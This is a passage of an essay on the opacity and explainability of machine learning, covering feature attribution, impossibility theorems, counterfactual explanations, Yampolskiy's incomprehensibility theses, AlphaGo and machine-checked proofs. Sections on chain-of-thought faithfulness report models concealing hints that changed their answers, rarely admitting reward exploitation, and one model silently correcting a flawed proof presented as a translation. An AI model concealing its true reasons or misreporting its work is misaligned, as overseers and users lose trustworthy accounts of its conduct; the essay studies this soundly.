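A linear formula with 10,000 terms multiplies each of 10,000 facts by a weight and adds up the results. At ten seconds a term, one person could check an output in about 28 hours. She could also say exactly what would happen if any single fact changed, so the formula is not opaque in Humphreys's stronger sense. It is somewhat opaque on Beisbart's scale, because no short list of reasons adds up to the result. She can judge whether each weight is reasonable if the facts are items such as income and missed payments, but if they are the brightnesses of 10,000 dots in a photograph, hardly any term means anything, even though she can read them all.

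**A decision tree with a million branches** asks a series of yes-or-no questions about each input. If the tree is well balanced, any input reaches one of a million end points after about twenty questions, so an applicant can get a short and complete account of her refusal. A regulator who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general would have to study all the end points. At ten seconds each, that would take almost a year of working eight hours every day. Creel warns against assuming that a whole system is clear because one path through it is. The tree that is clear to the applicant is opaque to the regulator, at least until he has a computer search it for the pattern he's worried about.

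**Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit** is the strangest of the four. In 1996 Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip with cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using a hundred cells and no clock. It succeeded after several thousand generations. Some cells had no connection that could have influenced the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value, and also when he moved the design to another part of the chip.

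The full design is a string of 1,800 ones and zeros, which fits on a page. Nothing was secret, Thompson was an expert, and the system was tiny, so large scale can't be the only technical source of opacity. The evolved circuit relied on physical quirks of that particular piece of silicon, which the design did not record. In Creel's terms, Thompson lacked knowledge of the run. He and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later worked out much, but not all, of the mechanism by measurement and experiment.

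Human experts in the trades often can't say how they know what they know. Professional chick sexers sort day-old chicks into males and females very quickly, a skill that traditionally takes long practice to learn. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar consulted a veteran sexer and wrote short instructions for the difficult cases, covering where to look and what shape to expect. People with no experience who read them improved from slightly better than guessing to about the level of experts on the same photographs. The knowledge had been opaque to most of the people who used it, but study made it possible to write much of it down.

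*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that deep networks produce what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called knowing how, the sort of knowledge a cyclist has, and in general not knowledge that comes with a rationale. The comparison with human skill is fair up to a point, but a network is much easier to experiment on than a human expert. Engineers can copy it, record every value inside it, switch off any unit and run the same case a thousand times. The expert, however, shares her questioner's concepts, so when she does find words for what she sees, he can usually use them.

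Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should trust opaque machine learning to make images of black holes only where other methods independently check the results. Where such checks exist, the two see little need to insist on an explanation. People trust a chick sexer for a similar reason, because anybody can see whether she was right once the chicks grow up.

### What disclosure and study can remove

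When a system is opaque because its formula is secret, disclosure may be enough if a skilled person can follow the formula. People who lack the training to understand a system can learn, or a specialist can explain it to them. But neither disclosure nor training makes clear what a billion weights do together.

No single person will ever be able to check a billion multiplications by hand, so large networks are essentially opaque as Durán and Formanek define the term. But the ten thousand clerks got around this limit and still did not know why the applicant was refused, so people must lack something other than the ability to check the arithmetic. Premise 2 is true if it refers only to this limit, but it then does little to support the rest of the argument.

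It is harder to say whether people could always come to understand *why* a network produces its outputs. Some features match concepts people already have, such as French or computer code, and study can in principle find them, but others may match nothing in human language. Humphreys raised this possibility in later work, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that he and Ramón Alvarado asked whether some such representations might be "permanently unknowable".

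They left the question open, and the history of science gives some reason not to assume the answer is yes. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find temperature or turbulence in it without already having those ideas. People did arrive at those ideas, and physicists later connected them to the motion of molecules. A feature without a name today may also get one if it is regular enough to be worth naming and somebody does the work. Whether mathematics rules this out for some systems is a separate question.

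Premise 2 is therefore true of neural networks as training leaves them, since what they have learned is not in a form people can read. But this does not show that nobody can translate it into a readable form. The opacity argument depends on that stronger claim to show that the choice between command and the gains is unavoidable.

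## What counts as an explanation

Whether a machine learning model can be explained depends on who the explanation is for, what exactly needs explaining, and what the explanation is for. Even if someone managed to translate a bank's neural network into a readable form, no single account of it would serve everyone who needs one. An applicant whom the bank has refused would want to know what to change before she applies again. A regulator would want to know whether the bank treats some groups worse than others, an engineer whether the model will still work next year, and a judge whether the refusal was lawful.

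### What people want when they ask why

An explanation can cover one decision or the whole model. The decision tree with a million branches was clear to the applicant but not to the regulator. An explanation of the whole model can likewise fail to explain one decision. "The model relies mostly on past repayments" may be true in general but irrelevant to an applicant who has never missed a payment.

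Even for one decision, the explanation depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan may be asking why it didn't grant the loan or why it didn't offer a smaller one.

People also mix up causes and justifications. A cause is whatever made the system produce the output, while a justification is a reason to think the output right. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent may refuse him and then notice that he has too little collateral. The lack of collateral may justify the refusal, but it didn't cause it. In Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, described a similar case, in which an applicant is told he had too little collateral and can't know whether he was really refused for his skin colour. Norvig added that people often decide first and make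 up the explanation when somebody asks. He suggested looking at many decisions together, which would show whether the bank lends to white applicants with equally little collateral.

The officer's account is plausible but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what caused the output. A faithful account can also sound implausible. For example, Pomerleau's Humvee swerved at the bridge because it had been steering by the grass, though a loose cable sounds more likely.

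Finally, an explanation does not prove that the output is correct. The grass fully explains an output that was wrong. Conversely, if a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how the program found the two numbers. Nobody can check a loan refusal this way, because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

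### One refusal explained in three ways

A hypothetical bank scores loan applicants with a short rule. The rule subtracts the applicant's debts in thousands from her income in thousands, then subtracts another 10 points if her income is below 40,000 *and* her debts are above 15,000. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of 37,000 and debts of 20,000 scores 37 − 20 − 10 = 7, so the bank refuses her.

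This is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. The calculation is the explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent how the model reached its result. The applicant can see the 10-point penalty and argue that it's unfair.

Now suppose a large neural network produces exactly the same scores. Nobody can follow its calculation, but people can still feed in numbers and look at what comes out. An explanation that a separate method produces this way, after the fact, is called post hoc.

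One family of post hoc methods, feature attribution, divides responsibility for the output among the inputs. A popular version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. It compares the applicant with a baseline, which here could be a typical customer who earns 50,000, owes 10,000 and scores 40. The gap to explain is 7 − 40 = −33 points. The method changes the customer's features to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect on the score.

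| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debts | −13 (from 40 to 27) | −20 (from 27 to 7) |
| Debts first, then income | −23 (from 30 to 7) | −10 (from 40 to 30) |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −18 | −15 |

The order matters because the penalty applies only when both features are bad, so whichever changes last takes the blame for it. Averaging splits the penalty evenly. The two values add up to −33, the whole gap, a property called completeness. (Real software compares the applicant with many past customers and, when there are a lot of features, only samples the combinations. Ten features already have more than 3.6 million orders.)

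On these figures, her income was the main reason for the refusal. If the comparison is instead with another typical customer, who earns 45,000, owes 5,000 and also scores 40, the values become −13 for income and −20 for debts. Her debts are then the main reason, although neither the applicant nor the bank's model has changed.

A counterfactual explanation instead names a change that would have led to another outcome. With an income of 39,000, the applicant would score 9 and still be refused, but at 40,000 the penalty would disappear and she would score 20. So the bank can tell her that it would have granted the loan if her income had been 3,000 higher. It could just as truthfully tell her that paying off 5,000 of her debts would have been enough.

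Anyone with access to the model can check either statement by running the model again, which is a great advantage over the officer's story about collateral. A bank can also provide counterfactuals while keeping its neural network, so requiring this kind of explanation needn't reduce accuracy. That weakens premise 5 (that requiring explanations means giving up the gains), at least for this purpose.

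But counterfactuals leave out a lot. The applicant still doesn't know that the penalty exists, let alone whether it's fair. The bank also chooses which true statement to give her, and may prefer the one that embarrasses it least. If she earns the extra 3,000 by changing jobs, she may be refused again by a model that also counts time with the same employer.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

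The −18 for income doesn't by itself show that more income would help. It would help in this example, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; also published in PNAS, 2024) proved that attributions don't support that inference in general. The result covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method.

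Two invented models that use only income illustrate this. Both give 30 points at an income of 40,000 and 50 points at 60,000. In model A, the score rises by one point for every extra thousand. In model B, it falls by one point per thousand until 50,000, then rises by three. When an applicant who earns 40,000 is compared with a customer who earns 60,000, income's attribution is −20 under both models, because completeness requires the only feature to account for the whole gap. But earning 3,000 more would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B.

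Suppose she tries to guess the direction from the attribution, and when she sees −20 she guesses "more income helps" 70 percent of the time. She is right 70 percent of the time if the bank uses A and 30 percent if it uses B. The two figures add up to 100 percent, as they would if she tossed a coin. The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both, so no strategy guarantees better odds than a coin toss.

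The theorem applies only if the feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and the comparison data include values outside the range that the question is about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to bend the way model B does. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions give the right answer. For extremely small changes, the slope of the output at the applicant's own values is also reliable, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still mislead.

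It is also a worst-case result, showing that troublesome models exist but not that training tends to produce them. To test whether it does, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image results are less worrying because the tests treated single pixels as features, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

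The paper recommends stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. In one example, the question is whether a 5 percent change in any of ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark moves the model's output by more than 1 percent. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can handle that many runs, but the number grows exponentially when features have to vary together.

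Later results concern correlated features, such as income and rent. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, but it also gives a positive result for attribution to whole groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every feature in order) at once, because equally good models may rely on different features. Suppose a bank retrains its network and the new one relies on rent where the old one relied on income. A faithful ranking has to change, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the two networks, and one that declares a tie isn't complete. A loan applicant could therefore get a different main reason after retraining, even though the new model is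 no better or worse.

These theorems show that a single number per feature isn't enough to answer every question people have about a model, not that neural networks are impossible to explain. Someone who only wants to know how 3,000 more in income would change the model's output can still raise the income by that amount and run the model again.

### A model's account of itself

Language models can also explain their answers in words when asked, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could check such an explanation against the model's internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

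The researchers had traced which internal features contributed to the answer, and they found no such procedure. One path estimated the sum at around 92. Another used the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. To test this account, the researchers replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for two numbers ending in 9, and the last digit of the model's sums changed as expected.

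Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. If so, the mismatch need not involve an attempt to deceive. The schoolbook account is also a valid justification, since anyone who follows it can confirm that 95 is correct. Its only failing is that it doesn't describe how the model got the answer. That hardly matters for a sum, but a loan applicant may need to know what actually caused the decision.

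The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it finds may come from the tool rather than the model. At the time, a person needed a few hours to understand the traced computation for a prompt of a few dozen words.

An explanation that a model gives after answering can't have caused the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers, is more likely to be faithful because the model can draw on that text as it goes. Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful examples. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was working out the square root of 64, and the researchers could see that step inside the model. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they included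 a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

### The hint experiments

Researchers can test for this kind of unfaithfulness without examining the model's internals. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

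*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time in these tests, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign of candour. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

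Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions, from undergraduate to graduate level and beyond, and always hinted at a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer in a text hint. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate varied greatly with the kind of hint but little with the model's size.

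| What the hint claimed | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

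The models mentioned hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that involved social pressure. Reading a model's reasoning therefore seems more useful for catching cheating than for catching flattery, since a model that gives in to the user's opinion often doesn't mention it.

These figures are only weak evidence that newer models are more honest. DeepSeek-R1, the one model in both studies, scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in the earlier one. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his criterion for an acknowledgment was broader. The scores also depend on the method of judging. One language model, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 69.7 percent of all cases as faithful. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel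 of models, counted 82.6 percent of the same cases as faithful. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 68.3 and 98.9 percent. A model may also switch answers by chance, in which case there is no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the model's reasoning. With a rough keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possible explanation is that an answer to a multiple-choice question may be only a line long. Either way, a person who sees only the answer misses most of the evidence.

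The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary test questions. One sign of unfaithfulness was that a model would give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. Faithfulness also seems to vary with where and how a model receives a cue, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

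A chain of thought can be incomplete and still useful to an overseer looking for particular kinds of behaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. But an applicant who wants the real reason for a refusal can't rely on the model's explanation, however reasonable it sounds.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

A faithful explanation must also help the person who receives it, and experiments on whether explanations do so have had mixed results. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues tested LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single example. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Of 27 students who saw some of its outputs, 10 trusted it. After they saw which parts of each picture the classifier had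 relied on, only 3 did. The number who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25, because the fault was easy to recognise once it was pointed out.

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The psychologist Derek Koehler had earlier found that merely giving an explanation for a claim makes people think it more likely to be true, even when no computer is involved.

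Readable models don't solve this by themselves. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also in 2021, ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

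## Whether some machine results are beyond human understanding

The people in the apartment experiment struggled with a model that anyone could read, and a better presentation might have helped them. A stronger claim is that capable machines would produce some results that no person could understand, however patient and well taught. If so, research on translating networks into readable terms can never fully solve the problem in premise 2 (that what the best systems learn is not in a form people can read).

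### Yampolskiy's two theses

Yampolskiy argues that there is a limit to how well humans can understand the decisions of intelligent systems. His unexplainability thesis is that, for some decisions, no explanation is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. His incomprehensibility thesis is that, for some decisions, no human can completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation.

If "comprehensible" means comprehensible to people, the theses are nearly equivalent, but unexplainability concerns the system giving the explanation, while incomprehensibility concerns the person receiving it. The system can simplify and lose accuracy, or it can report everything, which amounts to handing over a copy of itself. Yampolskiy thinks this would be a problem even for another AI. A human listener may also be unable to understand a perfectly accurate explanation. Yampolskiy's claims are about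 superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted situations, and he accepts that a program for tic-tac-toe is fully explainable.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a fully accurate explanation of a rule must contain enough information to determine what the rule does in every case, but a person can take in only a limited amount of information in a lifetime. Some rules have no description short enough for a person to take in. On this view, the most capable systems follow such rules, so nobody can fully understand them.

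There is clearly a limit to how much a person can take in. Someone who read a page every two minutes, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through about five million pages. Some rules must take more pages than that to state, because there are more possible rules than there are texts of that length or shorter.

### Counting the possible rules

A loan rule that looks at three yes-or-no facts about an applicant gives a yes or a no for each of the eight possible combinations of facts, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Only 128 different names can be made from seven ones and zeros, so at least half of the rules can't have their own seven-digit name. Eight digits are enough to name every rule, but a name that long is no shorter than a list of the rule's eight answers.

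With 30 facts there are 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion, so there are 2^(2^30) possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, holds 24,000 bits, so it can specify at most 2^24,000 of them. The number of possible rules has about 323 million digits, while the number a page can specify has about 7,200. Almost none of the rules fit on a page, whatever language or notation the writer chooses. Specifying an arbitrary rule takes about 45,000 pages, or half a year's reading at the pace above. With 40 facts it takes 46 million pages, or almost nine lifetimes of reading.

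Yampolskiy makes the same point about data compression. No method can shorten every string of digits without losing information, because there are fewer short strings than long ones.

But the counting argument applies to machines too. A network with a billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits, while an arbitrary rule on 40 facts needs about a trillion. So the network can't follow most of those rules either, let alone learn them. If loan defaults followed an arbitrary rule of this kind, the bank could learn nothing from old records about an applicant with a new combination of facts, and its network would predict no better than chance. A network that predicts well on new cases has found some regularity, so its rule belongs to a tiny, unusual minority. We can conclude almost nothing about that minority from the counting argument.

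Length may also be the wrong thing to measure. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. If every random choice in its training came from one recorded starting number, the rules of chess, the training program and that number would together determine every weight in the finished network, and all three would fit in a short book. By the standard of the counting argument, AlphaZero is easy to describe, but someone who had read the book would not know why it gave up a bishop on move 20. Yampolskiy himself quotes José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who say that the length of the shortest program that produces something (its Kolmogorov complexity) measures information, not how hard the thing is to understand.

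This means a system could be incomprehensible even though its description is short, which supports Yampolskiy's argument. But it also means that a theorem about description lengths can't establish which systems are incomprehensible. AlphaZero's moves are hard to understand because of the enormous amount of computation between its short description and each move.

### How hard explanations are to find

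In 2020 the computer scientist Pablo Barceló and three colleagues measured that kind of difficulty. They took three questions that a person might ask about a decision and worked out how the time needed to answer each one grows with the size of the model. "Easy" in the table means that the time grows moderately. "Hard" means that a method that was fast in every case could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

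| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Network with one layer | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the facts that would flip it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it, whatever the others are? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If only some of the facts are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

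Networks with several layers are the hardest to explain, as the opacity argument would suggest. More surprisingly, finding the smallest set of facts sufficient to determine a decision is also hard for decision trees, the textbook example of a readable model. A person can follow the branches that led to her refusal and still not know which of her answers mattered.

These results depend on an unproven conjecture, P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed answer is easy to check. Nearly all experts believe it, but the related theory is changing quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October 2026. That hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, so P ≠ NP could still be true if the hypothesis is false, though some hard problems could then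 be solved faster than people had assumed. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP on 23 November. The theorist Scott Aaronson then wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP itself might not be far away.

Researchers who study the inside of a network, rather than its inputs, often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour by itself. In 2024, Federico Adolfi and two colleagues proved that many versions of this search are hard in the same sense, even when various features of the network are kept small. Finding a good approximation is hard too. But they also found easier searches with useful results. For example, a fast method can find a circuit that produces the behaviour and contains at least one indispensable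 part, though it may not be the smallest such circuit.

In 2025, Shrisha Rao returned to Kolmogorov complexity, treating an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the model. He proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must disagree with it on some input. A model's complexity is defined as the length of the shortest program that computes it, so a program much shorter than that cannot match it on every input. He also shows that for models whose output changes smoothly, the length of an explanation that stays within a given error everywhere may have to grow exponentially with the number of input variables. With ten levels per variable, two variables give a hundred combinations and ten give ten billion. Explanations that cover only one region of the inputs can be far shorter and still accurate there.

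Rao concludes from this that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-readable explanations and negligible error. This conclusion concerns unrestricted capabilities, whereas a lending model works with a fixed list of facts and makes one kind of decision. A bank can also ask for an accurate account of one applicant's case without asking for a short approximation of the whole model.

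### What the theorems leave open

The hardness results are about the worst case, like the theorems on attribution. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a method may still be fast on a particular bank's network. Engineers who check chip designs solve large instances of "hard" problems every day, because real designs have structure that a search program can exploit. A bank also doesn't need the smallest set of facts. If four facts would settle the refusal and the bank names five, the applicant still gets a true explanation.

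Even a completely random rule allows true explanations of this kind. With 30 facts, chance alone usually leaves three or four that make no difference to a given decision, so about 26 or 27 facts are enough to determine it, and they fit on one page. That explanation would be accurate and readable but nearly useless, because a random rule has no pattern that would help anyone guess what happens to the next applicant.

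Yampolskiy's standard of 100 percent accuracy is also stricter than it looks. He compares people facing a superintelligence to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. One parent says that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join in the mother's tummy, and another says that the stork brings them. He presents both answers as ways of coping with a listener who can't understand DNA and fertilisation. But the seed-and-egg answer is incomplete rather than false like the stork answer, and a child who believes it can work out that a baby has two parents and grows inside one of them. If leaving something out counts as inaccuracy, a physicist's explanation of why a bridge stands is also inaccurate, because it doesn't mention every atom.

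He also argues that a person could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human brain has finitely many possible states and those minds have far more. That follows if understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states, but it usually doesn't. A ten-year-old can understand multiplication without having a separate mental state for each of the infinitely many multiplication problems.

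The theorems establish that some rules have no explanation that is both short and complete, and that finding the best explanation can take impossibly long. Whether the systems people build run into these limits has to be judged from cases, which usually come from games, engineering and mathematics.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than a professional would normally play at that stage. Commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied, and he lost the game.

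*Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues against discarding what nobody fully understands. It cites AlphaGo's move as a solution that people found unintelligible at first and later called ingenious.

The move was soon explained, at least in outline. AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it used both to search ahead. The first network, which had learned from human games, put the chance that a person would play the move at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo chose it anyway because the positions that followed looked good in its search. This explains why the move was so strange and why the program chose it, but Go players worked out its purpose themselves. The stone gave up some territory near the edge in return for influence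 over the centre, where it worked together with stones elsewhere on the board.

Professionals have since learned a good deal from programs like AlphaGo. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They found that after AlphaGo appeared, professionals played better and made more moves nobody had tried before. Memorised computer openings could account for part of the improvement, but a player who merely copies a program doesn't produce good new moves of her own. Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person at a given time, and by that definition move 37 was opaque to Lee that afternoon but much less so to a strong player a few years later.

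### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

The Go players learned informally, and nobody can say which ideas they took from the machine. Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a more direct test in PNAS in 2025, using AlphaZero and chess.

AlphaZero evaluates several continuations from a position and selects one. The researchers recorded the network's internal values along the selected continuation and along worse ones, then searched for a direction that separated the two sets of values, much like the arrows for "bridge" and "French" in the small example of superposition. Each direction they found might represent a chess concept.

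The researchers spent most of their effort filtering concepts. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether it was new to people, they compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and kept concepts that the human games captured poorly.

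Four leading grandmasters then each solved a set of positions, studied similar positions with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and solved a new set. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the second set than in the first, though the size of the gain varied a lot.

This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Only four grandmasters took part, each saw only a few dozen positions, and there was no control group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers never explained the concepts in words, so what the players learned was closer to a chick sexer's skill than to a rule that somebody could write down. The filter also removed every concept that the weaker network couldn't learn from examples, and those may be the ones that a grandmaster couldn't learn either. The experiment shows that some of the concepts a superhuman system uses are new to people but learnable,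 though it can't show how many others are beyond them.

### Radio chips that look random

Engineers have less need than chess players to understand a machine's results, as long as the product works. At the end of 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and colleagues in India published a method for designing the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals on a wireless chip. A human designer usually starts from familiar shapes and adjusts their dimensions. The new method divides the surface into small squares, each with or without metal. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2^400 patterns, far too many to try. A neural network learns to predict how a pattern will respond to radio waves, much faster than a full simulation can calculate it, and a search program uses the predictions to improve one pattern after another.

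The resulting shapes look like random blotches. The group had chips made, and the chips performed well. Sengupta said that the structures can work better than conventional ones even though people can't really understand them. He also said the method makes mistakes that human designers still have to correct.

"Can't understand" needs qualifying here, because physicists have known the equations that govern these structures since the nineteenth century. An engineer can calculate the current at every point in a given blotch, or remove one square and compute what changes, but she lacks a short reason why one shape works and another doesn't. She is still better placed than Adrian Thompson was with his evolved circuit, which depended on quirks of one piece of silicon that the design didn't record.

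There may be no reason why a particular square of the pattern contains metal. If millions of patterns meet the specification about equally well, the one the search happened to reach is partly an accident. A designer who understands a conventional shape can work out how to adapt it to a new frequency, but someone using a machine-generated pattern has to run the program again.

### Proofs that a computer can check and nobody has understood

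Mathematics provides the clearest test of Yampolskiy's theses because it has an exact standard for an accurate explanation. He says that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. But proofs can be arbitrarily long, and he infers that some will be too long or too complex for any person to understand.

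One such proof already existed when he wrote. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The proof that it can't be done splits the problem into a vast number of cases and took up 200 terabytes. A second program checked the proof, which no person will ever read.

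This proof is a very good example of incomprehensibility, unless somebody finds a shorter one, though machine learning played no part in it. People understand the method and why the check is trustworthy. They don't know why the limit falls at 7,825, and there may be no reason beyond the individual cases.

Language models, by contrast, now write proofs made up of definitions, lemmas and arguments like those in a human paper. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs also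 exist in Lean.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean breaks the argument into steps so small that a simple program can check each one against fixed rules. If the program accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A reader has to trust the checker and read the theorem's statement, but she can skip the proof.

This works very well for one of the manuscripts, which concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2, and the manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. The written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer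 (2026) therefore see little room for trickery. But they noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the manuscripts' formal statements match the original problems.

Juliano had proposed a related use of checked proofs for software. A learning system would first write a program that people can read. It would then write a faster version, which people may understand much less, and a proof that the two correspond. People could then use the faster version and rely on their understanding of the readable one.

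That works only if somebody has checked the correspondence, and with the mathematical papers this was the problem. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin with a deliberately faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 while the expression is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

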